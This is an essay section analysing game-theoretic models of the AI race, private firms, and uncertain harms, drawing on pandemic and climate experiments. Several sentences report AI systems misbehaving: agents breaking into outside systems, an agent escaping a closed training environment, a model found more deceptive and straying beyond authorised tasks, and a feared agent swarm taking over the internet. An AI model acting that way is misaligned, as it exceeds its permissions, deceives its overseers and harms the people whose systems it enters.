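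*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that even a small chance of doom can give a state reason to hold back if doom would be bad enough. It responds to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence would fail unless the chance of doom was well above 50 per cent, because a state can keep a nuclear bomb without using it, whereas building AGI and "firing" it are the same act. In the essay's model, a state whose rival holds back gains by racing only if the prize times the chance of success exceeds the loss from doom times the chance of doom. If doom is as bad as victory is good, racing alone is no longer worthwhile once the chance of doom exceeds 50 per cent. If doom is nine times as bad, that threshold falls to 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1 per cent.

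Passing that threshold makes an agreement possible but not easy. If the chance of doom is 10 per cent and the loss from doom is exactly nine times the prize, a state would have to be certain of its rival's restraint before holding back itself. If the loss were 18 times the prize, a 50 per cent chance of the rival's restraint would be enough, assuming that losing the race is as bad as winning it is good.

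An argument against racing has to show that a state would do worse by racing alone than by joint restraint, and warnings about how badly a joint race would end do not always show this. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) begin with the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to have in mind: 4 for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint, 2 for a joint race and 0 for holding back alone. They then lower the payoff for a joint race to 1 to allow for the many dangers of racing. That change alone leaves a prisoner's dilemma, because a state whose rival holds back still gets 4 by racing and only 3 by holding back.

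### Whether a larger disaster slows the race

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that the size of the catastrophe doesn't change the advantage of deploying AGI first. Suppose AGI is worth 3 to the first state to deploy it and nothing to the other, costs 1 to build, and has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, with a loss of 20 for each state. Deploying first is worth 0.85 × 3 − 0.15 × 20 − 1, or −1.45, while letting the rival deploy is worth −3, so deploying first is better by 1.55. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the payoffs would fall to −28.45 and −30, but deploying first would still be better by 1.55, because both states suffer the same loss whichever one deploys. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range in which states deploy AGI despite expecting a loss, and this range widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

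The catastrophe drops out only because Tan compares going first with letting the rival go first. If neither state deployed AGI, both would get 0, which is better than −1.45. These numbers therefore describe a trust dilemma, and Tan's racing states are in its bad equilibrium. Tan explains the difference from RAND's model similarly, saying that RAND's covers the time before a race begins, while Tan's covers a race already under way, in which each state assumes its rival will rush. The two models differ less in their mathematics than in whether a state can still expect its rival to hold back.

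The prospect of a worse catastrophe can speed up the race. If a state believes that its own AGI has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has an 80 per cent chance, it expects going first to cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 10 per cent. If a catastrophe means a loss of 20 units, this adds 2 units to the value of going first, and a greater loss would add more. Tan calls this added value the saviour premium. Both states may believe that they are the more careful one, though at most one can be right. In that case, the governments that worry most about disaster have the strongest reason to hurry.

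In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They model two firms but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can change its speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The risk of disaster depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. When the risk is high, the only equilibrium of the main type they study has the firms keeping the technology close to what safety research can handle.

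In Fudenberg and Koh's model, high risk can stop the race. A firm that pauses leaves its rival in front, and the firm in front determines the risk. If that risk is high enough, the rival will also want to pause to protect the profits it already earns, so a firm can stop first and rely on its rival's self-interest. States in Tan's model cannot do this because deploying AGI is a single act that ends the game. Restraint is easier when progress comes in many visible steps, and Fudenberg and Koh find that it becomes harder when firms can hide their latest systems for a time.

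Two months earlier, the same economists had published a less hopeful model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), in which stopping is irreversible and each firm may suspect that its rival might be a "crazy type" that never stops. If trust is low, both firms race until disaster strikes. Better monitoring does not always help, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait and let the rival stop first.

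### Thresholds for a pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, try to calculate how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would have to be before states preferred to pause. Two of the authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Their model has four main quantities:

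- The capability gap is how far one state is ahead of the other.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser ends up as well off as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is measured against the value of winning safely, which counts as 1.
- The uncertainty determines how much chance, rather than capability, decides who wins.

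A state that pauses has a safety level of 1, so no catastrophe follows if it wins. A state that races has a safety level of 0.85, which means a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins. The 0.85 figure is an informed guess based on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extremely bad outcomes.

In an example with two equal rivals, the winner's advantage is 1 and the uncertainty is 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. A state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning to about 0.818, and its payoff is 0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15C). When C is above about 1.6, that payoff is less than 0.5, so neither state wants to break a joint pause.

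A state whose rival is racing has a harder choice. If it races too, it gets 0.425 − 0.15C. If it pauses, it has a 0.182 chance of winning safely and otherwise faces the danger from its rival's system, for a payoff of 0.182 − 0.818 × 0.15C. Pausing is the better choice only when C is above about 8.9. The payoffs for three values of C show how the game changes:

| Cost C | Both pause | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race | Result |
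|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Both race |
| **5** | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Depends on trust |
| **10** | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both pause |

Roussel and colleagues call these three results Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. The middle range is wide, and the trust needed to justify pausing varies greatly within it. When C is 2, a state should pause only if it puts the chance of its rival pausing above about 79 per cent. When C is 5, about 20 per cent is enough, and when C is 8, about 3 per cent is enough.

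The fourth outcome, Subversion, needs a large capability gap. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states moved at the same pace. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the weaker state races because this raises its own chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. A large lead can therefore make the leader careful but still leave the world unsafe. With a smaller lead, both states may pause. If the leader's chance is 73 per cent and C is above about 4.3, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, and the rival then prefers to pause too.

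A smaller winner's advantage makes pausing easier. With equal rivals and W at 0.7, the threshold drops from 1.6 to about 0.8 for a joint pause and from 8.9 to about 5.9 for pausing alone. More uncertainty has a similar effect because a head start then has less influence on who wins.

### A race with no prize

Both thresholds equal a multiple of W, minus 1. When W is 0, they fall to −1, and since C cannot be negative, no state gains by racing, whatever its rival does. This is the closest the model comes to describing a pandemic, since a country gains nothing by being the first to spread a virus, though Roussel and colleagues do not apply their model to pandemics. Taken literally, the model implies that states should have had no difficulty cooperating against COVID-19.

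Scarce masks and vaccines explain some of the difficulty states had, but not the late lockdowns. Pausing carries no penalty in itself in the model, whereas controlling a virus meant closing schools and businesses. Suppose we keep W at 0, set C at 1 and subtract 0.1 from a state's payoff if it holds back. If both states hold back, each gets 0.9, and a state that stops while the other continues to hold back gets only about 0.75. But if its rival does not hold back, a state gets about 0.65 if it holds back and 0.7 if it doesn't. Even a small penalty for restraint therefore creates a trust dilemma when there is nothing to win.

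Holding back on AI would have drawbacks of its own, such as later medicines and lower returns on the money that companies have already put into data centres. A state that held back would also risk losing the advantage that goes to the winner of the race, and in this respect AI is the harder problem. It could be easier if states expected an uncontrolled AI to be far worse than a pandemic, because they would then have a stronger reason to hold back than they had in 2020.

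The winner's advantage may also be smaller than advocates of racing assume. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. A state at level 30 might be able to dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. If so, the winner would need a large lead to dominate its rivals, and it may never get one if they can steal or copy its models.

States could also deliberately reduce the advantage of going first. In Tan's model, no state has a reason to go first if the state that comes second receives half the prize. But the promise to share would have to be credible, and it would be hard to hold a state to that promise once it had gained a decisive military advantage.

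### What the models assume

The most important assumption in the model by Roussel and colleagues is that a state that "pauses" keeps developing superintelligence, only safely, and may still win. If both states pause, there is no danger of catastrophe, but one of them still eventually builds superintelligence, and when W is 1 the other loses everything. Roussel and colleagues describe their uncertainty variable as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, yet in their formulas one state always succeeds in building it.

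If pausing meant that a state really stopped, one of the main results would disappear. A state that stopped while its rival raced would certainly lose and would still face the 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, for a payoff of −0.15C. By racing it would get 0.425 − 0.15C, which is better at every value of C. A state would then not stop alone however severe the catastrophe, which is also RAND's result. A joint stop could still work, and states content with their present position might prefer it to a safe race that one of them must lose.

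This changes again if each additional racer adds to the danger. If each of two racers had its own 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk would be about 28 per cent, and a state would prefer to stop alone once C was above about 2.8. As in the weakest-link game, one reckless developer would be enough to cause a catastrophe, but here a state could still reduce the risk by not racing. Abraham and colleagues likewise note that their results would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one.

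The models also give both governments the same estimate of the danger. If one government puts C at 5 and the other puts it at 1, the sceptic races whatever its rival does. The more worried government would have kept a joint pause, but it races too if it knows its rival's estimate. So one sceptical government can be enough to start a race, and evidence that convinces only one of them may achieve nothing. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, citing opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at a British summit in 2023, and the safety institutes that several governments then set up. These show that governments have noticed the danger, but a government gives up far less by setting up an institute than by leaving a race.

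Treating each state as a single player hides conflicts within it. Roussel and colleagues note that an American administration also faces a presidential election every four years, and may therefore choose a short-term success that harms the country later. They expect that adding players would make a pause harder to keep. They also let the states choose only once, which rules out the threat of retaliation that sustains cooperation in RAND's repeated game.

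Finally, states can sabotage each other as well as pause or race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes this third option. In its basic game, the United States and China would grow most by cooperating, but they end up sabotaging each other. Powerful new weapons and the possibility of a first strike worsen this outcome. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries.

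### The beliefs that decide the question

The models differ most about extreme dangers:

| Model | Small danger | Larger danger | Extreme danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | Both race | Depends on trust | Depends on trust |
| Roussel and colleagues | Both race | Depends on trust | Both pause |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Both race | Depends on trust | Both slow down |
| Tan | Both race | Both race | Both race |

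Much of this difference depends on whether a state makes itself safer by holding back while its rival races. Holding back helps if the careful state might still win, or if the rival would slow down in its own interest once ahead, but not if AGI arrives in one sudden leap that the rival will take regardless. So the speed of AI progress matters as well as its danger. A government that expects years of visible steps can hold back first and see what its rival does, while one that expects a sudden leap needs assurance about its rival before holding back.

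A government must also decide how much worse catastrophe would be than defeat. Katzke and Futerman recall the physicist Arthur Compton, who considered the chance that the first atomic test would burn up the atmosphere and thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk the end of mankind. For someone with that view, C is very large, and even a small chance of disaster is a reason to hold back. Someone who thinks defeat would mean permanent tyranny, and that this is about as bad as extinction, has a C close to zero and would race even after accepting that the risk is 15 per cent. Research on AI safety can narrow disagreements about the chance of catastrophe, but not about whether catastrophe is worse than defeat.

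A government's conduct reveals little about which of these beliefs it holds. States race in both a prisoner's dilemma and the bad equilibrium of a trust dilemma, in the first because they want to get ahead and in the second because they expect others to race. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor, but admits that this sounds odd when everyone is visibly racing.

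The two situations call for different remedies. Reliable inspections would help two governments that are racing out of fear, since each would stop if it knew that the other had. Inspections would not help with governments that would rather keep racing even if their rival stopped, until those governments saw the danger as greater or the prize as smaller.

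## Private firms and the number of parties

Most models of an AI race have two players, usually the United States and China. But companies build most advanced AI, and a government that promised restraint would have to get its companies to keep the promise. Private ownership therefore affects how many parties have to agree and what they want.

### How many have to agree

Managing AI's risks may require cooperation from far fewer parties than containing a virus, which takes nearly every state because an outbreak anywhere can restart the spread. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) observe in *Global AI governance* that the capacity to develop and regulate AI is highly concentrated, so an agreement between China, the European Union and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks. They write that, in theory, this leaves more room for agreement than in health, where power is more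 widely spread.

Three parties have three two-way relationships to manage, while the 193 members of the United Nations have 18,528. Trust is also easier in a small group, as the slip-rate calculation showed. The agreements that large groups reach on AI tend to be weak. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021. By the time Roberts and colleagues wrote, fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO to put it into practice, and the rest had faced no consequences.

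The three large parties want different things, however. Roberts and colleagues describe Europe as preferring new regulation, the United States as more hands-off, and China as combining industry self-discipline with targeted laws. Even the G7 countries, which are allies, disagreed about what kind of international rules to write.

The few parties that matter also have the most to give up. In the weakest-link model, rich countries could pay a poor one to control a virus better, but nobody can pay the United States or China to give up a lead in AI. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

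### Published models and falling costs

The number of parties can also grow. An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and developers of open-weight models publish them. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model, and nobody can recall the copies. If the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, stay only some months behind the strongest American ones, then within a year or so anyone could download a model with an ability that only a few companies have today.

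Using AI is also becoming much cheaper. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $10,000 now would cost about $60 in two years. Some costs have fallen faster. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

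Building a new leading model is still expensive. In 2024 Emery-Xu and colleagues estimated that the computing power for many of the most advanced uses of AI cost around $100 million. Training a model takes vastly more computing power than running it, so many more people can run a model than could have built it. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. This gives a handful of governments some control over who can build the next model, but not over a model that is already on thousands of computers.

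The number of parties that must agree depends on the danger. To prevent a loss of control over the most advanced AI, it may be enough to bind the few companies able to build it. But once a model with a dangerous ability is published, anyone with a copy may cause harm, and preventing misuse becomes like containing a virus that is already circulating. A small group of states could delay this problem by agreeing on what their companies may publish, but that would demand more of Chinese developers, who lead in open-weight models, than of American ones.

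### A remedy and a source of danger

Companies were among the better cooperators during the pandemic. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences cites the American company Pfizer's work with the German company BioNTech, and AstraZeneca's work with Oxford University.

Vaccine makers sold a remedy, largely under purchase contracts with governments. They had strong reasons to work fast, and their speed benefited the public as long as regulators still checked the results. Because doses were scarce, the public also benefited when more than one company succeeded. The contracts helped rich states get vaccines ahead of COVAX, but mainly because those buyers wanted priority.

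Even political rivalry helped to spread the vaccines. China sold and donated doses, mostly to countries in its Belt and Road infrastructure programme, and India, Russia and the United States offered doses of their own because they feared losing influence. Rivals might also give away AI models to gain influence, but this would spread the danger along with the benefits.

The model an AI company builds is both its asset and the source of the danger. Hurrying leaves the company less time to find out whether the model is safe, but it loses customers and investors when a competitor succeeds. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) explains that such companies spend too little on preparing for failures because the company that slows down bears the cost, while everyone benefits, including its competitors. Companies also prefer vague commitments because these leave them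 more room to bargain with regulators.

Mengesha cites an Anthropic proposal that would let a developer relax its required safeguards if another developer passes a dangerous level of capability without them. Relaxing safeguards in that situation is the best reply in the weakest-link game and may be sensible for a single company, but if every company did it, they would all fall to the standard of the most reckless developer.

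### The race inside each country

Suppose two American companies compete for a market worth 10 to the winner, and each has an even chance. A company that skips some safety tests raises its chance to 70 per cent, but adds one percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe. The catastrophe would cost the company's owners 20 and the whole country 1,000. On average, the company gains 2 and loses 0.2 by skipping the tests. The country loses 10 on average and gains nothing, since an American company would have won the market anyway.

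The other company has the same incentive. If both skip the tests, their chances are even again, and each is 0.4 worse off than if both had run them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but a government can require both companies to run the tests, and both should welcome the rule.

The race between countries makes governments reluctant to slow their own companies. A rule that slows every American company may help Chinese ones, and fast progress by American companies gives China a reason to hurry. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI credits commercial competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, and notes that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems.

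Emery-Xu and colleagues considered whether professional norms could restrain such a race. In 1975, biologists who had paused their research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different sources) met at Asilomar in California, agreed on safety rules, and resumed the work under them. Norms like these work if a profession agrees on its aims and if colleagues' disapproval matters more to its members than profit or national security. A later Asilomar conference on AI produced principles but no concrete measures to contain the risks.

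One company's restraint may achieve little. Thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Maven, a Pentagon programme that could improve the targeting of drone strikes, and Google let its part lapse. Maven continued without Google and was helping to strike targets in Iran by 2026.

National laws are stronger than norms because governments can punish violations. Emery-Xu and colleagues think such laws work well for harms that stay within a country. If France protects its citizens' privacy and the United States does not, Americans suffer. But a country that restricts its own development of powerful AI without a wider agreement is much like one that disarms alone. Companies exploit the fear of falling behind. When Mistral, a French AI developer, lobbied to have European rules relaxed, it argued that they could hold it back against foreign competitors. National standards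 also often exempt national security work, so they may not cover the projects that a rival government fears most.

For these reasons, Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that powerful AI needs some form of international governance. They think a regime modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could be a foundation for it. Such a regime would keep the technology within a small group of states, but those states could still compete with each other, so it would deal with misuse better than with a race between the United States and China.

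### The companies' proposals in 2026

Shared rules could leave all the companies better off, and some have asked for them. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI was increasingly building its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems in the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

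The plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic committed to doing whether or not others followed. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The second step needs government support because some of the coordination is legally difficult, since competition law exists partly to stop rival companies from agreeing to hold back their products.

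OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, responded favourably. Karpf (2026) was more suspicious in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noting that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would suit the leader best. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise expect a company confident of winning to prefer weaker rules or rules that keep newcomers out. Amodei's motives matter less if the rules are good, but they are a reason not to let the companies write the rules alone.

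That same month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of its standards in tests of whether AI behaves as its developers intend. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, September 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI says it also paused work on its strongest models that month because an AI agent had broken out of a closed training environment.

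These decisions slightly favour cooperation between states, because they show that a leading developer will sometimes accept a delay without waiting for its competitors, which no developer does in the simplest models of a race. But OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and a foreign government that sees a company cancel a release still cannot tell what the company is doing with its unreleased models.

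On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman argued that shared rules would keep careful developers from falling behind.

They suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward a week earlier. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Models that predict better score lower, so a limit would be a score that developers agree not to go below until they can monitor their models well enough. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*,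 points out that the proposal does not specify what the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He offered to collaborate and published Anthropic's own figures, which AI companies rarely do. However, he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate, and that limiting it would push companies towards reinforcement learning. In this second stage of training, models learn tasks such as solving science problems and writing code. The proposal's perplexity figures do not reflect this stage, so a company could stop at the limit in the first stage and make up the difference in the second. Arms control had the same difficulty when a 1972 agreement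 between the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers but not warheads, and both sides then put more warheads on each missile.

This exchange is the most useful thing the companies did in 2026 for cooperation between states, because governments cannot limit something nobody knows how to measure. It is still far from a treaty. Two American competitors have compared figures they calculated themselves, and they disagree about whether the measure is good enough.

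### What the American government has done

President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" at the White House on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Common audits could later help the United States show that its companies were complying with an international agreement, but voluntary audits offer China little reassurance.

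In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted more restraint than the government did, and sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a supplier that might endanger national security. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

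The government was the obstacle to restraint in this case. The ruling also makes American companies' promises less useful to other countries, because the government may punish a company for limiting what the American military can do with its models. China could not rely on such a promise unless the American government had made it too.

Congress could make some promises binding. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how far they go:

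| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** | No binding federal safety standards |
| **MONITOR Act** | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| **SAFE AI Act** (draft) | Evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

None of the three is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Any of them would make it easier for the United States to keep an agreement with another country, since it cannot credibly promise to restrain its companies without the power to do so.

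Not all of the companies oppose regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for federal legislation that would include outside evaluators and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that states should mostly be free to go further, and that companies that obey the law should still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness. But Amodei also backs three bills on chips as a way to restrain China. Roberts and colleagues recall that a Chinese delegate told the UN Security Council in 2023 that American export controls were undermining cooperation on AI. His company is therefore asking for laws that would help the United States keep an international agreement, but also for controls that make China less willing to sign one.

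### Whether private ownership helps

Commercial secrecy hampers cooperation even when a company invites outsiders in. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers, but the deletions also leave foreign governments with less evidence to judge by. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* partly makes up for this with figures on how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

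Roberts and colleagues found that some industry figures had used talk of an arms race to lobby for more public money and less regulation at home, which also weakens trust abroad. Amodei wants to slow AI down but rejects a pause, partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's strategy of leading the race to improve standards encourages others to race too.

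Contacts between companies have so far done little to offset this. Pfizer and BioNTech came from allied countries, and the second step of Amodei's plan includes only companies in democracies. Contact with China has mostly gone through governments. Amodei credits the White House with taking steps during President Xi's state visit in September to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Altman was reportedly going to attend the state dinner (Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*), but attending a dinner involves far less cooperation than the joint work that produced the vaccines.

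The best reason for optimism is that companies have to obey the law. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that states are notorious for breaking treaties, but that even governments that lag in AI can fine a company like Google billions of dollars. Governments also have few leading developers to regulate, and some are asking for common rules.

For now, private ownership probably makes cooperation worse, because companies add a second race and governments have mostly not used their power to stop it. Binding laws in both the United States and China could reverse this, since each government would then have a few known companies to control. This opportunity may not last. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect that states may try to close the gap with the companies as they recognize how powerful AI is. If governments took over the most advanced projects, they would have no race between companies left to regulate,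 and no court could fine the developers for breaking an agreement.

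## Uncertain and disputed harms

A single sceptical government can start an AI race, so cooperation depends on what governments believe about the danger and on what evidence could change their minds. Governments had death counts for COVID-19 in 2020, but they have only forecasts of the worst harms AI might cause, and the forecasters disagree.

### What governments could see

By the spring of 2020, any government could follow COVID-19 deaths day by day, although the figures were much too low. Chatham House, a London research institute, gives an official toll of more than 7 million and cites estimates of 19.2 to 36.3 million excess deaths (deaths beyond the number expected in normal years). Even so, a health minister in April 2020 could not doubt that the virus killed people, and could tell from week to week whether deaths were rising.

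Governments with much the same evidence chose different policies. Sweden relied mostly on voluntary measures, New Zealand tried to eliminate the virus, and China imposed strict limits on movement and compulsory quarantine. Chatham House thinks that disputes over the virus's origin, politicised expertise and a search for someone to blame prevented the shared sense of threat that cooperation needs. These differences and disputes arose even though people could count the harm from the pandemic. The gravest harms from AI have not happened, so governments have to rely on what experts expect.

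### What experts expect

A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the median of the 1,321 answers was 5 per cent, with the middle 90 per cent ranging from 0 to 70 per cent. Kauk put the same question to 241 AI models. Their median answer was 10 per cent, with the middle 90 per cent ranging from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent. The models' answers probably reflect what people have written, including published surveys, so an official who asked a few chatbots would get similar answers even though experts disagree widely.

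More recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey of AI experts and others that ran from 19 May to 10 June. It asked about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive die within five years. That would be over 20 times the highest of the COVID-19 estimates. The median expert gave these chances:

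| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| **Rapid** | 1% | 5% | 10% |

With slow progress, AI would still be only a capable assistant in 2030, while with rapid progress it could match or beat the best people at both mental and physical work. So part of the dispute about how dangerous AI is comes from disagreement about how fast it will improve, which the next few years should settle.

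Some researchers object to surveys of this kind. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 people invited to take the 2023 survey. He declined because he thought its questions promoted the idea of AI as a threat to human existence, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many other sceptics also declined, the published estimates are too high. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a survey of more than 4,000 researchers, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) complain that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate and draw attention to extreme promises and threats.

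Expert estimates of the risk vary so widely that a government can find one to support almost any policy. If a government would stop racing once the chance of disaster passed 10 per cent, an adviser who puts the chance at 2 per cent will recommend racing, and one who puts it at 30 per cent will recommend seeking an agreement. Even a shared estimate might not stop the race. Rendall and colleagues expect that officials who found falling behind a rival unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

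### Where the catastrophe begins

At least in the laboratory, uncertainty about how bad a disaster would be has a very different effect from uncertainty about where it begins. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested both with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg. Barrett and Dannenberg had climate change in mind but did not tell the students.

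The students played in groups of ten. Each had €11 to spend on poker chips for a common pool. A player's first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the pool fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. Before buying, each player proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

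Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, or 15 per player. A fair share cost €6, and if everyone bought one, each player got back €7.50 and avoided the loss of €15. If the others bought exactly their shares, a player who bought even one chip fewer would cause the whole group to suffer the loss. The game was therefore a trust dilemma. Eight of ten groups avoided the loss, and in each of the other two, a single player bought far fewer chips than pledged. When the players knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it.

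Other groups knew only that the threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, with every value equally likely. Only 200 chips would guarantee safety, and the group as a whole would have done best to buy them all. But within that range, each additional €1 chip reduced the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction was worth 15 cents to the buyer, so with the usual 5 cents the buyer got back 20 cents, while the group as a whole gained €2. Each player therefore did better by not buying the chip, which turned the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma.

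Twenty groups faced an uncertain threshold, and half of these also faced an uncertain loss. Sixteen bought too few chips to have any chance of success. The other four still had at least an 80 per cent chance of disaster, and disaster struck all four. The players talked as if they would cooperate. In the groups where only the threshold was uncertain, they proposed an average of 166 chips, pledged 158 and bought 77. About 82 per cent of these players bought less than they had pledged, compared with 2 per cent of the players who knew the threshold.

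Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then asked how much uncertainty it takes to ruin cooperation:

| Threshold (chips) | Value of one more €1 chip to its buyer | Groups sure to avoid disaster |
|---|---|---|
| **Exactly 150** | €15.05 if it is the last one needed | 8 of 10 |
| **145 to 155** | €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| **140 to 160** | €0.80 | 0 of 10 |
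| **135 to 165** | €0.55 | 0 of 10 |
| **100 to 200** | €0.20 | 0 of 10 |

Buying a chip pays off for the buyer only if the threshold's range is narrower than about 16 chips, and cooperation broke down as this calculation predicts. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, a range of 10 chips, the six groups that were not sure of success still had at least a 30 per cent chance of it. When the threshold lay between 140 and 160, a range of 20 chips, disaster struck every group.

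### Students and states

Barrett and Dannenberg see the same pattern in climate diplomacy, where countries agree on a goal and then pledge too little to reach it. But the students in the experiment played a single round for small sums of money and, unlike states, could not punish anyone or sign a binding treaty.

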